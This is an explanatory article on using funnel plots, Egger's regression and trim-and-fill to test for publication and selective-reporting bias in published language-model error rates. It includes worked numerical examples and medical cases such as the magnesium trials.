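# Testing for publication bias in reported language-model error rates: funnel plots and trim-and-fill on company and academic sources

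## Missing results in reports of language-model performance

Publication bias is the distortion in a body of evidence that arises when a study's result affects whether the study is made public. In medicine, the usual worry is that a drug looks better than it is because disappointing trials were not published. Medical statisticians have developed tests for signs of missing trials in the pattern of published ones. The best-known tests start from a funnel plot, a scatter plot of study results against their precision.

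Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now have a large literature of test results. Much of it comes from the companies that build and sell the models, which have obvious reasons to prefer some results to others. As in medical reviews, the published error rates may therefore not be representative of all the rates measured, which is a problem for anyone who combines them. Funnel-plot tests seem a natural way to check for this bias.

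### One error rate, and many together

If a language model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, its error rate is 10%. Most reports instead give the accuracy, which is 100% minus the error rate, or 90% here. The questions and their scoring rule make up a benchmark, a fixed test that people use to compare models.

A different 100 questions of the same kind would probably have produced a slightly different figure, perhaps 8% or 13%. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

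SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of wrong answers (the share of right answers gives the same result) and n is the number of questions. In the example, 0.1 × 0.9 / 100 is 0.0009, and the square root of that is 0.03, or 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 4% to about 16%. With 1,000 questions and the same 10% error rate the standard error falls to just under 1 point, and with 10,000 questions to 0.3.

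The formula treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger, hypothetical pool of similar questions, and the standard error describes uncertainty about performance on that pool. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, the US standards agency NIST makes a related distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on similar questions in general. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, so it can badly understate the uncertainty when several of them concern the same passage of text. On the reading test DROP, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for this grouping, compared with 0.44 without.

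Reports of model performance often omit the standard error, a practice *evalci* (2026) criticises. Readers can usually estimate it if the report gives the number of questions, but some reports omit that too. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), an audit of papers that use one language model to grade another, found that 70.0% stated the number of test items and 19.8% stated whether anyone had repeated the evaluation.

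A meta-analysis combines results from several studies into one estimate. In its simplest form, it weights each result by one over the square of its standard error. The 10% error rate above has a standard error of 3 points. An invented second study with 150 wrong answers in 1,000 has an error rate of 15% and a standard error of about 1.1 points. The second study therefore gets roughly seven times the weight of the first, and the combined error rate is 14.4%.

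This average makes sense if both studies measured the same thing and differ only by chance, but studies often measure different things. Real differences in the quantity being measured are called heterogeneity, and collections of language-model results have a great deal of it. *Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations* (Nouri, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2025) combined 36 studies from 2023 and 2024, most of them of the now old models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The error rates ranged from 10% to 57%, with a combined rate of 28%. I², a measure of heterogeneity that estimates the share of the variation not explained by chance, was 99%. One of the studies, which gave the same 2,700 questions to both models, shows why. GPT-3.5 got 42% wrong and GPT-4 got 14% wrong, each with a standard error of less than 1 point. An average of such results describes neither model, and it changes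 with the mix of published studies.

### Three forms of reporting bias

Sterne, Sutton and colleagues (2011) give the standard medical advice on these tests in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses*. They use "reporting bias" as the general term for cases where the nature and direction of results influence what reaches the public. They list three consequences for a meta-analysis, all of which have counterparts in the testing of language models.

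In publication bias proper, a whole study is missing or very hard to find. A developer might test a new model, see an error rate of 30% where competitors have 20%, and release neither the model nor its results. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), an analysis of how design choices affect open models, notes that people tend to release models that do well and that some poor variants may never appear in any report. It says it cannot comment on those variants because outsiders cannot observe them. Missing results do not prove bias on their own. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) relied on published scores, so its comparison largely excluded organisations without technical reports, however well their models performed. Some of these organisations may have withheld bad results, but others may never have run the tests.

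Selective outcome reporting means leaving some results out of a study that is published. For example, a company might run twelve benchmarks but report only nine in its release announcement. Here too, an outsider can see only that results are missing. The AI Agent Index, a survey of what developers disclose about AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, found no public information for 198 of its 1,350 fields, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. We can't tell from this count which of the missing entries involve tests that were run but not reported.

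A reviewer can sometimes check whether missing figures are associated with unfavorable results. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) tested whether, in scientific work that uses AI, authors were more likely to report computing costs when their method performed well. Among 1,122 records, the presence of a cost figure had no detectable relation to whether the AI method had beaten the alternative (p = 0.814). This is mildly reassuring about one kind of omission, but the check relied on reported performance, which authors may also have reported selectively.

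The third form, selective analysis reporting, leaves no gap. Someone tries several prompts, settings or versions of a model and publishes the best score. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Academic researchers can do the same. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) studies an imagined researcher who uses a language model to label data and keeps changing the setup until the labels support the desired conclusion. The paper's tasks contain no real effect, so any support for the conclusion comes from the choice of setup.

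Suppose a developer tests five prompts, each with a true error rate of 10%, on separate sets of 100 questions and publishes only the lowest error rate. Each result has a standard error of 3 points. The lowest of the five is on average about 1.16 standard errors below the true value, so the developer can expect to publish roughly 6.5%. In practice, all the prompts usually face the same questions and fail on many of the same ones, so their results differ less from one another. If the five results have a correlation of 0.75, the expected understatement halves and the published figure is about 8.3% on average.

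In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) work out this effect for public rankings of models. They use 27 hidden variants as their reference case because Meta had reportedly tested that many before one release. A lead over a competitor then has to meet the same statistical threshold as after 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how similar the variants are. The usual error bars don't account for this, and outsiders can't simply correct for it because the number of tries and their similarity are private.

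Trying several prompts is acceptable in itself, and a prompt that really works better will also do better on new questions. The distortion comes from the part of the gain that was luck, and from comparing a tuned score with a competitor's untuned one.

### Error rates that are wrong for other reasons

An error rate can mislead even when no results are missing. The benchmark may contain wrong answers or measure something other than what its name suggests. The Decoder's *Most LLM benchmarks are flawed, casting doubt on AI progress metrics* describes a review of 445 benchmark papers that found weaknesses in almost all of them. The questions may also have been in the model's training data (contamination), or the model may find the answers while taking the test. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found that scores on one set of science tasks fell by 0.447, on a scale from 0 to 1,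 once the model could no longer reach the paper that contained the answers. It also found that a scoring fault on a different benchmark gave full marks to an empty submission.

These faults can matter more than any selection of results, but they are a separate problem, and publishing every result would not remove them. Keeping the questions secret might help with contamination, and NIST has started a programme that tests models on hidden data, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). A test for missing studies would not detect these faults if they lowered every error rate in a collection by the same amount, because the whole plot would shift sideways and keep its shape.

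### What companies and academics gain

Reported error rates come mainly from company reports and academic papers. In a company report, a developer gives results for its own model. The report can be a technical report, a system card (a document about a model's abilities and risks) or a release announcement. An academic paper, usually by university researchers, introduces a benchmark or tests models that other people made.

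A company benefits from reporting a low error rate. Yang and Chen note that claims based on public rankings influence which models people deploy and where funding goes, and *VERA-MH* (2026), which presents a safety test for mental-health chatbots, describes evaluations as a way to win publicity and money. The same paper notes that a developer may also have an innocent reason to publish a new test alongside a new model, because the model has outgrown the old tests. Developers also have some reason to be accurate, because other people can rerun public tests. The research organisation Epoch AI does this for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and compares its results with the developers' published figures.

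For most results, no such comparison exists. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, and for 98.2% of them only one party had reported a score. Company reports seldom include evaluations by third parties. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on downloadable models and found such evaluations in 8. In 22 of the 40, some or all of the competitors' scores came from other reports, which may have used different test conditions.

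Academics usually have no model to sell, but they need to publish, and a striking result in either direction helps. A new benchmark attracts more attention if the leading models fail it, while a proposed use for a model looks better if the model succeeds. There is fairly direct evidence of a bias towards reporting successes. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (2021) reports a survey of language-processing researchers who take part in organised competitions, in which 70% said they tended to report positive rather than negative results. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) found signs of both publication bias and selective outcome reporting in papers that apply machine learning to the equations of fluid flow. A bias towards reporting striking failures is plausible, but the case for it rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

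Sterne and colleagues warn that a funnel plot can look symmetrical despite publication bias if the published findings point in opposite directions and the unreported ones point in neither. This could happen in a field where researchers publish striking failures and successes but leave out the unremarkable results in between.

Company and academic figures can also differ because they cover models of different ages. *Frontier Lag* (2026) finds that academic evaluations tend to use models well behind the best available, by about ten months on average in its main collection. Older models usually make more mistakes, so academic papers would show higher error rates than company reports even if both sides published everything.

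### The untested question

Can funnel-plot tests detect whether companies report only their favourable error rates? How does combining company reports and academic papers in one review affect the tests? Searches up to December 2026 found no published study that used these tests to compare company and academic error rates.

Several studies come close to such a test. Nouri and colleagues used a funnel plot and Egger's test, a regression that checks whether results change with their standard errors, but they included only peer-reviewed papers. *Why you shouldn't fully trust ChatGPT* (2025) has the right mix of sources. It gathers ChatGPT's error rates from academic studies, technical reports and other material outside the journals, and shows their spread in boxplots. The project Donahue describes in *Close, But How Close?* doesn't use a funnel plot, but directly measures the gap between developers'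 scores and independent ones for the same model and benchmark.

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* comes closest in method. It estimated how much particular design choices improve accuracy, using about six benchmarks for each, then regressed those estimates on their standard errors to see whether the noisier ones were larger. The corrected effects were small and did not change the paper's conclusions. But the paper tested the benefits of design choices rather than error rates, and it did not separate company results from academic ones.

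Some very large reviews could not have used the tests because they did not record effect sizes. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) covers 11,628 studies but extracts no effect estimates from them, so it marks reporting bias as not applicable. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) counts how many papers report an improvement but does not record how large each improvement is. It instead compares papers from named journals and conferences with preprints.

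Medical trials give some reason to suspect reporting bias in language-model results. Sterne and colleagues identify reporting bias as a likely cause of asymmetric funnel plots for antidepressant trials, because the drugs earned vast revenues, researchers could choose among hundreds of outcome scales and flexible analyses, and few trials were publicly registered before they began. Much of this also applies to commercial language models, with benchmarks in place of outcome scales and prompts in place of analyses. The funnel-plot tests may be harder to apply to language models, because Sterne and colleagues wrote their advice for randomised trials, in which each study compares a treated group with a control group, and they call its applicability to other kinds of study unclear.

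## How a funnel plot and Egger's test look for missing studies

Small studies have more chance error than large ones, so their results scatter more widely around the true value. In their 1984 book *Summing Up*, Light and Pillemer proposed using this fact to look for missing studies by plotting each study's result against its size. If all the studies come from one population, the points form a funnel that narrows as the studies get larger. If there is publication bias, there should be "a bite out of the funnel", a phrase from the book quoted in *The case of the misleading funnel plot* (Lau, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2006).

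### Reading the plot

Modern funnel plots usually show each study's result on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, which is inverted so that the most precise studies are at the top. Sterne and Harbord (2004), in *Funnel plots in meta-analysis*, prefer the standard error to the number of participants because the precision of a trial that counts deaths, for example, depends on the number of deaths as well as the number of patients. Two trials of very different sizes can therefore be equally precise.

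A vertical line marks the combined result of the meta-analysis, and two slanted lines, 1.96 standard errors to either side of it, form a triangle. For results in percentage points, the triangle is about 4 points wide at a standard error of 1 point and about 16 points wide at a standard error of 4. If the studies all measure the same thing and none is missing, about 95% of them fall inside the triangle, spread evenly on both sides of the vertical line.

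Suppose a drug has a modest real benefit, and researchers tend to publish only statistically significant results. The large trials detect the benefit and are published. A small trial reaches significance only if chance exaggerates the benefit, so small trials that show little benefit, or some harm, go unpublished. The funnel plot then has a gap at the bottom on the unfavourable side, and the average of the published studies is too high.

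The gap depends on the drug having some real effect. If the true effect is close to zero, significant results on both sides get published and the non-significant small studies are missing from the middle of the plot, as Palmer (1999) explains in *Detecting Publication Bias in Meta-analyses*. This can produce the symmetrical but biased plot that Sterne and colleagues warn about.

A funnel plot can be asymmetric for reasons other than missing studies. Many statisticians therefore prefer the term "small-study effect", which means a tendency for small studies to give different results from large ones, whatever the reason.

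### Egger's test

Egger, Davey Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test*, replaced the visual judgement with a regression. They divide each study's result y by its standard error SE, which gives the number of standard errors between the result and zero. They then fit a straight line that relates this ratio to the study's precision, 1/SE:

y / SE = a + b × (1 / SE)

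If every study measures the same true effect and none is missing, the line should pass through the origin, with a slope b equal to that effect. A very small study has a precision near zero, so its ratio should also be near zero, apart from chance. If small studies have systematically higher results, they pull up the left end of the line and raise the intercept a above zero, so the test uses the intercept to measure asymmetry.

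Multiplying the equation by SE gives the second form:

y = b + a × SE

Here the analyst fits the line to the results themselves and weights each study by 1/SE², the inverse of its variance. The analyst can draw this line on the funnel plot. The measure of asymmetry, a, is now the slope, and b is the intercept. Sterne and Harbord note that the two tests are algebraically identical. This equivalence depends on the weights, however. Some versions, such as one described in *Tests for publication bias are unreliable in case of heteroscedasticity* (2021), add an estimate of the real variation between studies to each variance, and their results can differ from the original test's.

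The test checks whether the intercept a is further from zero than chance would readily explain. Because meta-analyses usually contain few studies, Egger and colleagues accepted a p-value below 0.1 as evidence of asymmetry, instead of the usual 0.05. They also ran the first regression with and without weights and kept whichever intercept was further from zero, which makes the test more likely to find asymmetry but also raises the risk of a false positive.

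In an invented example, six evaluations compare a company's new model with the same competitor, and each result is the new model's accuracy advantage in percentage points. Other things being equal, an evaluation with four times the standard error has a sixteenth as many questions, so evaluations E and F are much smaller than A and B.

| Evaluation | Advantage (points) | Standard error | Precision | Advantage ÷ standard error |
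|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| B | 2.4 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| C | 4.0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| D | 4.8 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| E | 8.0 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| F | 9.6 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.4 |

The ratios in the last column are the same at every level of precision, so the fitted line in the first form of the regression is flat, with an intercept a of 2.2 and a slope b of zero. In the second form, the fitted advantage is 2.2 times the standard error, which is 2.2 points for A and B, 4.4 for C and D, and 8.8 for E and F.

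An ordinary meta-analysis weights each result by its inverse variance, which is 1 for A and B, 1/4 for C and D, and 1/16 for E and F. The weighted advantages add up to 7.7 and the weights to 2.625, so the average advantage is 2.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 4.1. The regression line reaches zero at perfect precision, which suggests that an enormous evaluation would find no advantage, but a reader who saw only the meta-analysis would conclude that the new model is clearly better.

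Selective publication could produce these figures. Each advantage is 2.0 or 2.4 standard errors, just past the 1.96 needed for statistical significance. If the two models were equally good and the company published only significant advantages, those advantages would average about 2.3 standard errors regardless of evaluation size. But the figures would look the same if the small evaluations happened to cover subjects in which the new model really is much better.

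Six studies illustrate the arithmetic but are too few for a real test. Suppose a seventh evaluation, with a standard error of 4, showed the competitor ahead by 6 points. The intercept would drop from 2.2 to 0.8, and its p-value would be about 0.5.

Some analysts use b as a corrected estimate of the effect, since it is the predicted result of a study with no chance error. Moreno, Sutton and colleagues (2009), in *Assessment of regression-based methods to adjust for publication bias*, illustrate this with simulated trials from which they removed unfavourable results. The true effect was 0.40 on their scale, the ordinary average was 0.58, and the regression line gave 0.38 at a standard error of zero. The correction works here because missing studies caused the trend. Sterne and colleagues are unsure how useful it is more widely, because an analyst with real data can seldom tell whether bias,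 real differences or chance produced the slope. Trim-and-fill, another correction based on the funnel plot, estimates how many studies are missing.

### The magnesium trials

The best-known example is magnesium infusion for heart attacks. Small trials in the 1980s and early 1990s suggested that it prevented many deaths, but ISIS-4, a trial with about 58,000 patients, then found no benefit.

Sterne and Harbord list the deaths in 15 of these trials, including ISIS-4. They measure the effect with the odds ratio, the odds of dying with magnesium divided by the odds without it. A value below 1 favours magnesium. In one trial from 1986, 9 of 135 patients who received magnesium died, compared with 23 of 135 who did not, so the odds ratio is (9/126) / (23/112), or 0.35. The regression uses the logarithm of the odds ratio, here −1.06, because halving and doubling the odds then give values equally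 far from zero. The standard error of the logarithm is the square root of 1/9 + 1/126 + 1/23 + 1/112, or 0.41. In ISIS-4, 2,216 of 29,011 patients died with magnesium and 2,103 of 29,039 without it. The odds ratio is 1.06, and its logarithm has a standard error of only 0.03.

An inverse-variance average of the 14 smaller trials gives an odds ratio of 0.58, a large benefit from magnesium. Adding ISIS-4, which receives about 90% of the weight, brings the combined odds ratio to 1.01. Egger's regression on all 15 trials has an intercept of about −1.7, with a standard error of 0.3. The intercept is negative because the small trials have lower odds ratios, which favour magnesium.

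Egger and colleagues found asymmetry even without ISIS-4, with an intercept of −1.36 (p = 0.005) for an updated collection of the earlier trials. A reviewer who had run the test would have had good reason to distrust the average.

The cause of the asymmetry is less clear. Sterne and colleagues doubt that publication bias explains all of it, because many of the favourable small trials were not statistically significant, and a preference for significant results should have kept those from being published too. They suggest that the small trials had flawed methods, or that doctors had adopted other effective treatments by the time of the large trials, so magnesium had less additional benefit. The later MAGIC trial, which gave magnesium on top of those treatments, also found no effect on deaths.

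Egger and colleagues wrote, however, that the trial data did not support changing treatment as an explanation for the asymmetry. When Sterne and Harbord split the trials by decade, the asymmetry came more from the 1990s than from the 1980s. Small trials in the 1990s still reported large benefits, while big trials in the same years found little or none. This makes poor methods or selective publication a more plausible explanation than changes in treatment over time.

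Magnesium was one of eight treatments for which Egger and colleagues could compare a meta-analysis with a later, larger trial. The two disagreed in four cases, and each time the meta-analysis had shown a larger benefit. The test found asymmetry in three of these four and in none of the four cases where the two agreed. The exception was a meta-analysis of only six trials of aspirin in pregnancy, which became asymmetrical when the researchers added nine more trials. These results are encouraging, but eight cases are too few to show much about how often the test would be right in general.

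Egger and colleagues also applied the test to 75 other meta-analyses and found asymmetry in 38% of those from four leading medical journals and 13% of those from the Cochrane Collaboration, which produces systematic reviews. At a threshold of p < 0.1, about 10% would show asymmetry by chance, so the Cochrane figure is barely above what we would expect without bias.

### Judging by eye, and the limits of the test

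Many reviewers judge the plot by eye. Lau and colleagues report a survey in which researchers judged simulated funnel plots, some with publication bias and some without. They were right 53% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

Simmonds (2015), in *Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots*, simulated thousands of meta-analyses and counted how many of the less precise studies fell on each side of the centre line. Lopsided plots were common even when no study was missing. In a plot of ten studies, the five smallest all had to fall on the same side before chance became an unlikely explanation. In a plot of 50, the 25 smallest had to split at least 18 to 7. Simmonds also examined 19 real studies of whether teachers' expectations affect pupils' IQ scores, which an earlier work had used to illustrate asymmetry. The less precise studies split six to two, which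 chance could easily produce.

Egger's test did better on false alarms, keeping them at the intended rate, but it often missed real bias. It had at least a 50% chance of detecting bias only when the suppression of studies was extreme or the collection was large, for example more than 50 studies. These simulations favoured the test, because whole regions of the funnel were empty in the biased collections. When Simmonds let some unfavourable studies through, or added real differences between studies, the test detected bias even less often.

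Reviewers have often ignored these limits. Lau and colleagues searched the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, for reviews published between July 2003 and June 2005 that used these methods. The reviews applied them to 34 meta-analyses, only five of which had at least ten studies and no significant heterogeneity. Most of the reviews still stated firmly that publication bias was present or absent.

### The 2011 recommendations

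Sterne and colleagues wrote their 2011 advice partly in response to such misuse. As a rule of thumb, they advise against testing for asymmetry with fewer than ten studies, and they add that substantial heterogeneity can raise the minimum well above ten. They also advise against testing when the standard errors are all similar. The points then lie along a horizontal line, with no small studies to compare with large ones.

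The tests have low power, meaning a low chance of detecting real asymmetry, so a non-significant result does not rule out bias. Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. Suppose half of all collections are truly asymmetrical and the test gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. About one in nine of its significant results is false if it detects 80% of the real cases, compared with one in three if it detects only 20%.

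Sterne and colleagues stress that a significant result shows asymmetry, which has several possible causes. These include selective reporting, poor methods in small studies, real differences between small and large studies, the choice of the statistic on the horizontal axis, and chance. Knowledge of the field and the direction of the asymmetry can help to tell them apart. Publication bias is an unlikely cause if the small studies look less favourable than the large ones, since researchers would have little reason to withhold their best results. It is also unlikely if none of the studies is statistically significant.

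For the same reason, they recommend drawing lines on the plot that mark levels of statistical significance. Selective reporting is a reasonable suspicion if the gap lies where results would be non-significant, but some other cause is more likely if it lies where results would be highly significant. They also ask reviewers to choose the test in advance as far as possible and to report every test they run, to guard against selective reporting by the reviewers themselves. They conclude that these tests suit only a minority of meta-analyses.

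The recommended test depends on the kind of result. Egger's test is suitable for differences between averages, such as a difference in blood pressure. For odds ratios it has a fault, because the standard error of a log odds ratio is mathematically linked to the odds ratio itself. According to Harbord, Egger and Sterne, in *A modified test for small study effects in meta-analyses of controlled trials*, this can produce too many false alarms when the treatment effect is large, when there are few events per trial or when all the trials are of similar size. Three other tests try to avoid the problem:

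- Harbord's test compares the number of events in the treated group with the number expected if the treatment had no effect. The difference is Z and its variance is V. The test regresses Z/√V on √V, as Harbord, Harris and Sterne explain in *Updated tests for small-study effects in meta-analyses*.
- Peters' test keeps the log odds ratio but relates it to one divided by the number of participants, instead of to the standard error.
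- Rücker's test applies an arcsine transformation to the event rates, after which the standard error depends almost entirely on the number of participants.

Sterne and colleagues accept any of the three tests when the variance of the true log odds ratios between studies is below 0.1. Above that level, only a version of Rücker's test that allows for heterogeneity has worked reasonably well. All three tests were designed for trials that compare two groups.

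### Five conditions

Asymmetry is good evidence of selective reporting only if five conditions hold.

1. **Precision varies between studies and is not itself a function of the result.** If the formula for the standard error contains the result, the two can rise and fall together although no study is missing. This happens with the standardised mean difference, a common measure in animal research that divides the difference between two groups by the spread of the data. *Standardized mean differences cause funnel plot distortion in publication bias assessments* (2017) re-examined five meta-analyses whose authors had found asymmetry and attributed it to publication bias. When the vertical axis used only the number of subjects, the asymmetry disappeared in three of the five.

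2. **The results are independent.** The regression treats each point as a separate piece of evidence. If ten points come from the same participants, one accident of sampling can move all ten, and the p-value will be too small. Chen (2026), in *Evaluating methods for testing publication bias in meta-analyses with confounding covariates*, notes that studies in education and psychology commonly contribute several related results.

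3. **Unfavourable results are withheld more often, or distorted more, when studies are small.** Medical researchers usually assume this, because a small trial can vanish without anyone noticing and a large one can't. Small studies also have more chance error, so someone who tries several analyses can find a more flattering result. Selective reporting that flattered every result equally would leave the funnel symmetrical.

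4. **Nothing else links the result to the size of the study.** Egger and colleagues found asymmetry among trials of special hospital assessments for elderly patients. Stuck, Rubenstein and Wieland (1998), replying under the same title as the original paper, attributed it to real differences between the trials. Sterne and Harbord give a possible mechanism: experienced geriatricians were more likely to be actively involved in the smaller trials, which may have made the care more effective.

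Chen simulated collections of 20, 50 or 80 studies with no missing results, in which two study characteristics affected both the result and, through study size, the standard error. When the regression left out both characteristics, its false-alarm rate rose from the intended 5% to between 50% and 100% in the worst cases, and it increased with the number of studies. Including both brought the rate back to about 5%, but including only one did not fully correct it. A reviewer therefore has to know which characteristics matter and have data on them. Even then, with 50 studies, the regression usually had less than an 80% chance of detecting real selection.

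5. **The reviewer's selection of sources does not depend on results.** A funnel plot can show only the studies that the reviewer found and included. Egger and colleagues point out that favourable trials are easier to find, because other authors cite them more, English-language journals are more likely to print them, and their own authors sometimes publish them more than once. They expect these biases to affect small studies most. A reviewer who relies on citations and English-language journals could therefore produce an asymmetrical plot even if every trial had been published somewhere.

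## How trim-and-fill estimates missing studies

Duval and Tweedie (2000), in *Trim and Fill*, describe a method that estimates how many studies are missing from a meta-analysis, then recalculates the average as if those studies had been available. Egger's test measures only how lopsided the funnel plot is. Trim-and-fill needs little more than ranking the results, whereas earlier methods with the same aim needed elaborate models and a lot of computing. In 2009, Moreno and colleagues thought it was probably the most widely used way to adjust a meta-analysis for publication bias.

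Trim-and-fill starts from a lopsided funnel plot, in which some studies on one side have no counterparts on the other. The analyst removes these studies ("trim"), finds the centre of the rest, then puts the removed studies back and adds an invented mirror image of each across that centre ("fill").

### The algorithm

Duval and Tweedie assume that n studies were published and k were not, and that the k unpublished studies had the most extreme results on one side. If higher results are better, as with the benefit of a drug, the missing studies would be the k lowest. Duval and Tweedie also assume that the results of all n + k studies would be symmetrical around the true effect.

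To look for missing low results, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Estimate the centre with an ordinary meta-analysis of all n studies.
2. Rank the studies by their distance from the centre, ignoring direction. The nearest has rank 1 and the furthest has rank n.
3. Estimate k from the ranks with one of the formulas below. Round it to the nearest whole number, and use zero if it is negative.
4. Set aside the k highest results and estimate the centre again from the rest.
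5. Rank all n studies again around the new centre and re-estimate k. Repeat until k stops changing.
6. Put the trimmed studies back. For each one, add an invented study at the same distance on the other side of the final centre, with the same standard error. Then calculate the average and its confidence interval from the real and invented studies together.

To look for missing high results, the analyst first reverses the sign of every result.

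Duval and Tweedie give three formulas for k and prefer two of them, R0 and L0. (The third, Q0, tends to give estimates that are too high.) The simpler one is

R0 = γ − 1

where γ is the number of high results that lie further from the centre than the furthest low result. If nothing is missing, the furthest study is equally likely to be high or low, like the toss of a coin, and so is the next furthest. The run of high results before the first low one then has an average length of 1, which is why the formula subtracts 1. If the k lowest results are missing, the run is longer by k on average. R0 is therefore right on average, but it is imprecise. Its standard error is √(2k + 2), which is 2.4 studies when two are missing.

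The coin-toss model also gives a significance test. If no studies are missing, a run of at least three high results has a probability of 1/8, so R0 is 2 or more in 12.5% of collections. R0 is 4 or more in only 3.1%. An analyst who requires an R0 of at least 4 will detect seven missing studies about 80% of the time.

L0 uses all the ranks:

L0 = (4T − n(n + 1)) / (2n − 1)

where T is the sum of the ranks of all the results above the centre. The n ranks add up to n(n + 1)/2. In a symmetrical collection the high results should have about half of that total, which makes the top of the fraction zero. If low results are missing, T is larger. L0 falls short when a large share of the studies is missing: with 15 published studies and 10 missing ones, it averages only 6.6 even if the analyst knows the true centre.

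Neither formula contains the standard errors, which affect the centre only through the weights in the average. Unlike Egger's regression, trim-and-fill therefore gives an estimate even when all the studies are equally precise. In that case, the estimate depends entirely on the shape of the distribution of results.

### Ten models with nothing missing

Suppose ten language models take the same benchmark and all ten results are public. The error rates are 8, 9, 9.5, 10, 10.5, 11, 12, 21, 26 and 34%. If we assume for simplicity that the results are equally precise, they have equal weights and their mean is 15.1%.

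A reviewer uses R0 to look for missing low error rates. The best model, at 8%, is 7.1 points below the mean. Two models on the high side, at 26% and 34%, are further from the mean, so γ is 2 and R0 is 1. The reviewer sets aside the 34% model, which lowers the mean to 13.0%. The best model is now 5 points from the mean and the 21% model is 8 points away, so γ rises to 3 and R0 to 2. The reviewer then sets aside the 26% model as well, and the mean falls to 11.375%. R0 is still 2, so the trimming stops.

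The reviewer then puts the two models back and adds their mirror images. The 26% model is 14.625 points above the centre, so its image has an error rate of −3.25%. The image of the 34% model has an error rate of −11.25%. Neither rate is possible, because an error rate can't be negative. The mean of all twelve error rates is 11.4%, almost 4 points below the correct figure.

metafor's *Trim and Fill Analysis for 'rma.uni' Objects*, a manual page for a statistical software package, describes an option that keeps invented proportions between 0 and 1. In this example it would set both images to 0%, and the adjusted mean would be 12.6%. The average would then include two perfect models that never existed.

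L0 gives a different result. The three weak models have ranks 6, 9 and 10, which sum to T = 25. Because 4 × 25 is less than 10 × 11, L0 is negative and the reviewer adds no studies.

The result also depends on which side of the funnel plot is assumed to be missing studies. A reviewer who suspects companies of hiding bad results would look for missing high error rates. R0 is then zero, because the model furthest from the mean has an error rate above it. L0 is 0.53, which rounds to 1, so the procedure adds one model with an error rate of 23.8%.

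| Missing results sought | Formula | Models added | Adjusted mean error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | R0 | 2 | 11.4% |
| Low | L0 | 0 | 15.1% |
| High | R0 | 0 | 15.1% |
| High | L0 | 1 | 15.9% |

The adjustment in the first row is large because the results are skewed. Seven models have similar error rates and three have much higher ones, so the results have a long tail on one side. Trim-and-fill assumes that a complete set of results would be symmetrical, so it treats the lack of a matching tail as a sign of missing studies.

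An R0 of 2 has a p-value of 0.125, so it is not statistically significant. But the significance test also assumes symmetry, and skewed collections produce long runs more often than coin tosses do. If a collection of 20 models contained each of the ten error rates twice, R0 would be 5 and the p-value about 0.016, so the reviewer would find statistically significant evidence of missing studies even though the collection is complete.

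The choice of formula also matters in real reviews. Shi and Lin (2019), in *The trim-and-fill method for publication bias*, applied the method to 29,932 medical meta-analyses from the Cochrane database. Among the 18,562 with yes-or-no outcomes, R0 indicated at least one missing study in 40% and L0 in 67%. A single outlier can also change the estimate. In one meta-analysis of eight studies, every formula gave an estimate of zero missing studies, but after the most extreme study was removed, L0 gave an estimate of two.

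Shi and Lin report that authors rarely say which formula they used. By default, many programs choose the side using Egger's regression, which can contradict what a reviewer knows about the field. Shi and Lin recommend choosing the side based on which results people would want to suppress, and trying all three formulas.

### Simulations with and without real differences

Duval and Tweedie tested their method on simulated collections of 25, 50 or 75 studies, from which they removed none, five or ten of the lowest results. The true effect was zero in every study, so a 95% confidence interval should lie wholly above zero in only 2.5% of collections. With ten of 50 studies missing, it did so in 20% of collections before adjustment and 4% after adjustment with R0. With ten of 25 missing, the figures were 41% and 17%. The method therefore worked well when a fifth of the studies were missing, but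 only partly when two-fifths were.

When no studies were missing, R0 averaged about 0.5 and L0 averaged between 1 and 2, because negative estimates are counted as zero, which raises the average. Duval and Tweedie therefore warn against reading much into small positive estimates.

These simulations satisfied the method's assumptions. Collections in which the true effect varies between studies are harder for the method. A large study whose true effect is unusual can lie far from the centre of the funnel plot, and the algorithm may then add a counterpart that never existed.

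In *Adjusting for publication bias in the presence of heterogeneity* (2003), Terrin, Schmid and colleagues ran simulations using odds ratios to compare trim-and-fill with a selection model, which estimates how the chance of publication depends on a study's p-value. According to Almalik (2024), in *Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis with continuous outcomes*, the selection model performed better, but its calculations sometimes failed to converge on an answer. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson cite the 2003 paper in a Data Colada blog post, *Trim-and-Fill is Full of It (bias)* (2014), as evidence that trim-and-fill can correct for bias that does not exist and so underestimate effects.

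However, Terrin, Dowd and Schmid noted in *Comparison of selection models in meta-analysis* that researchers rarely applied selection models, an alternative to trim-and-fill, and knew little about their performance.

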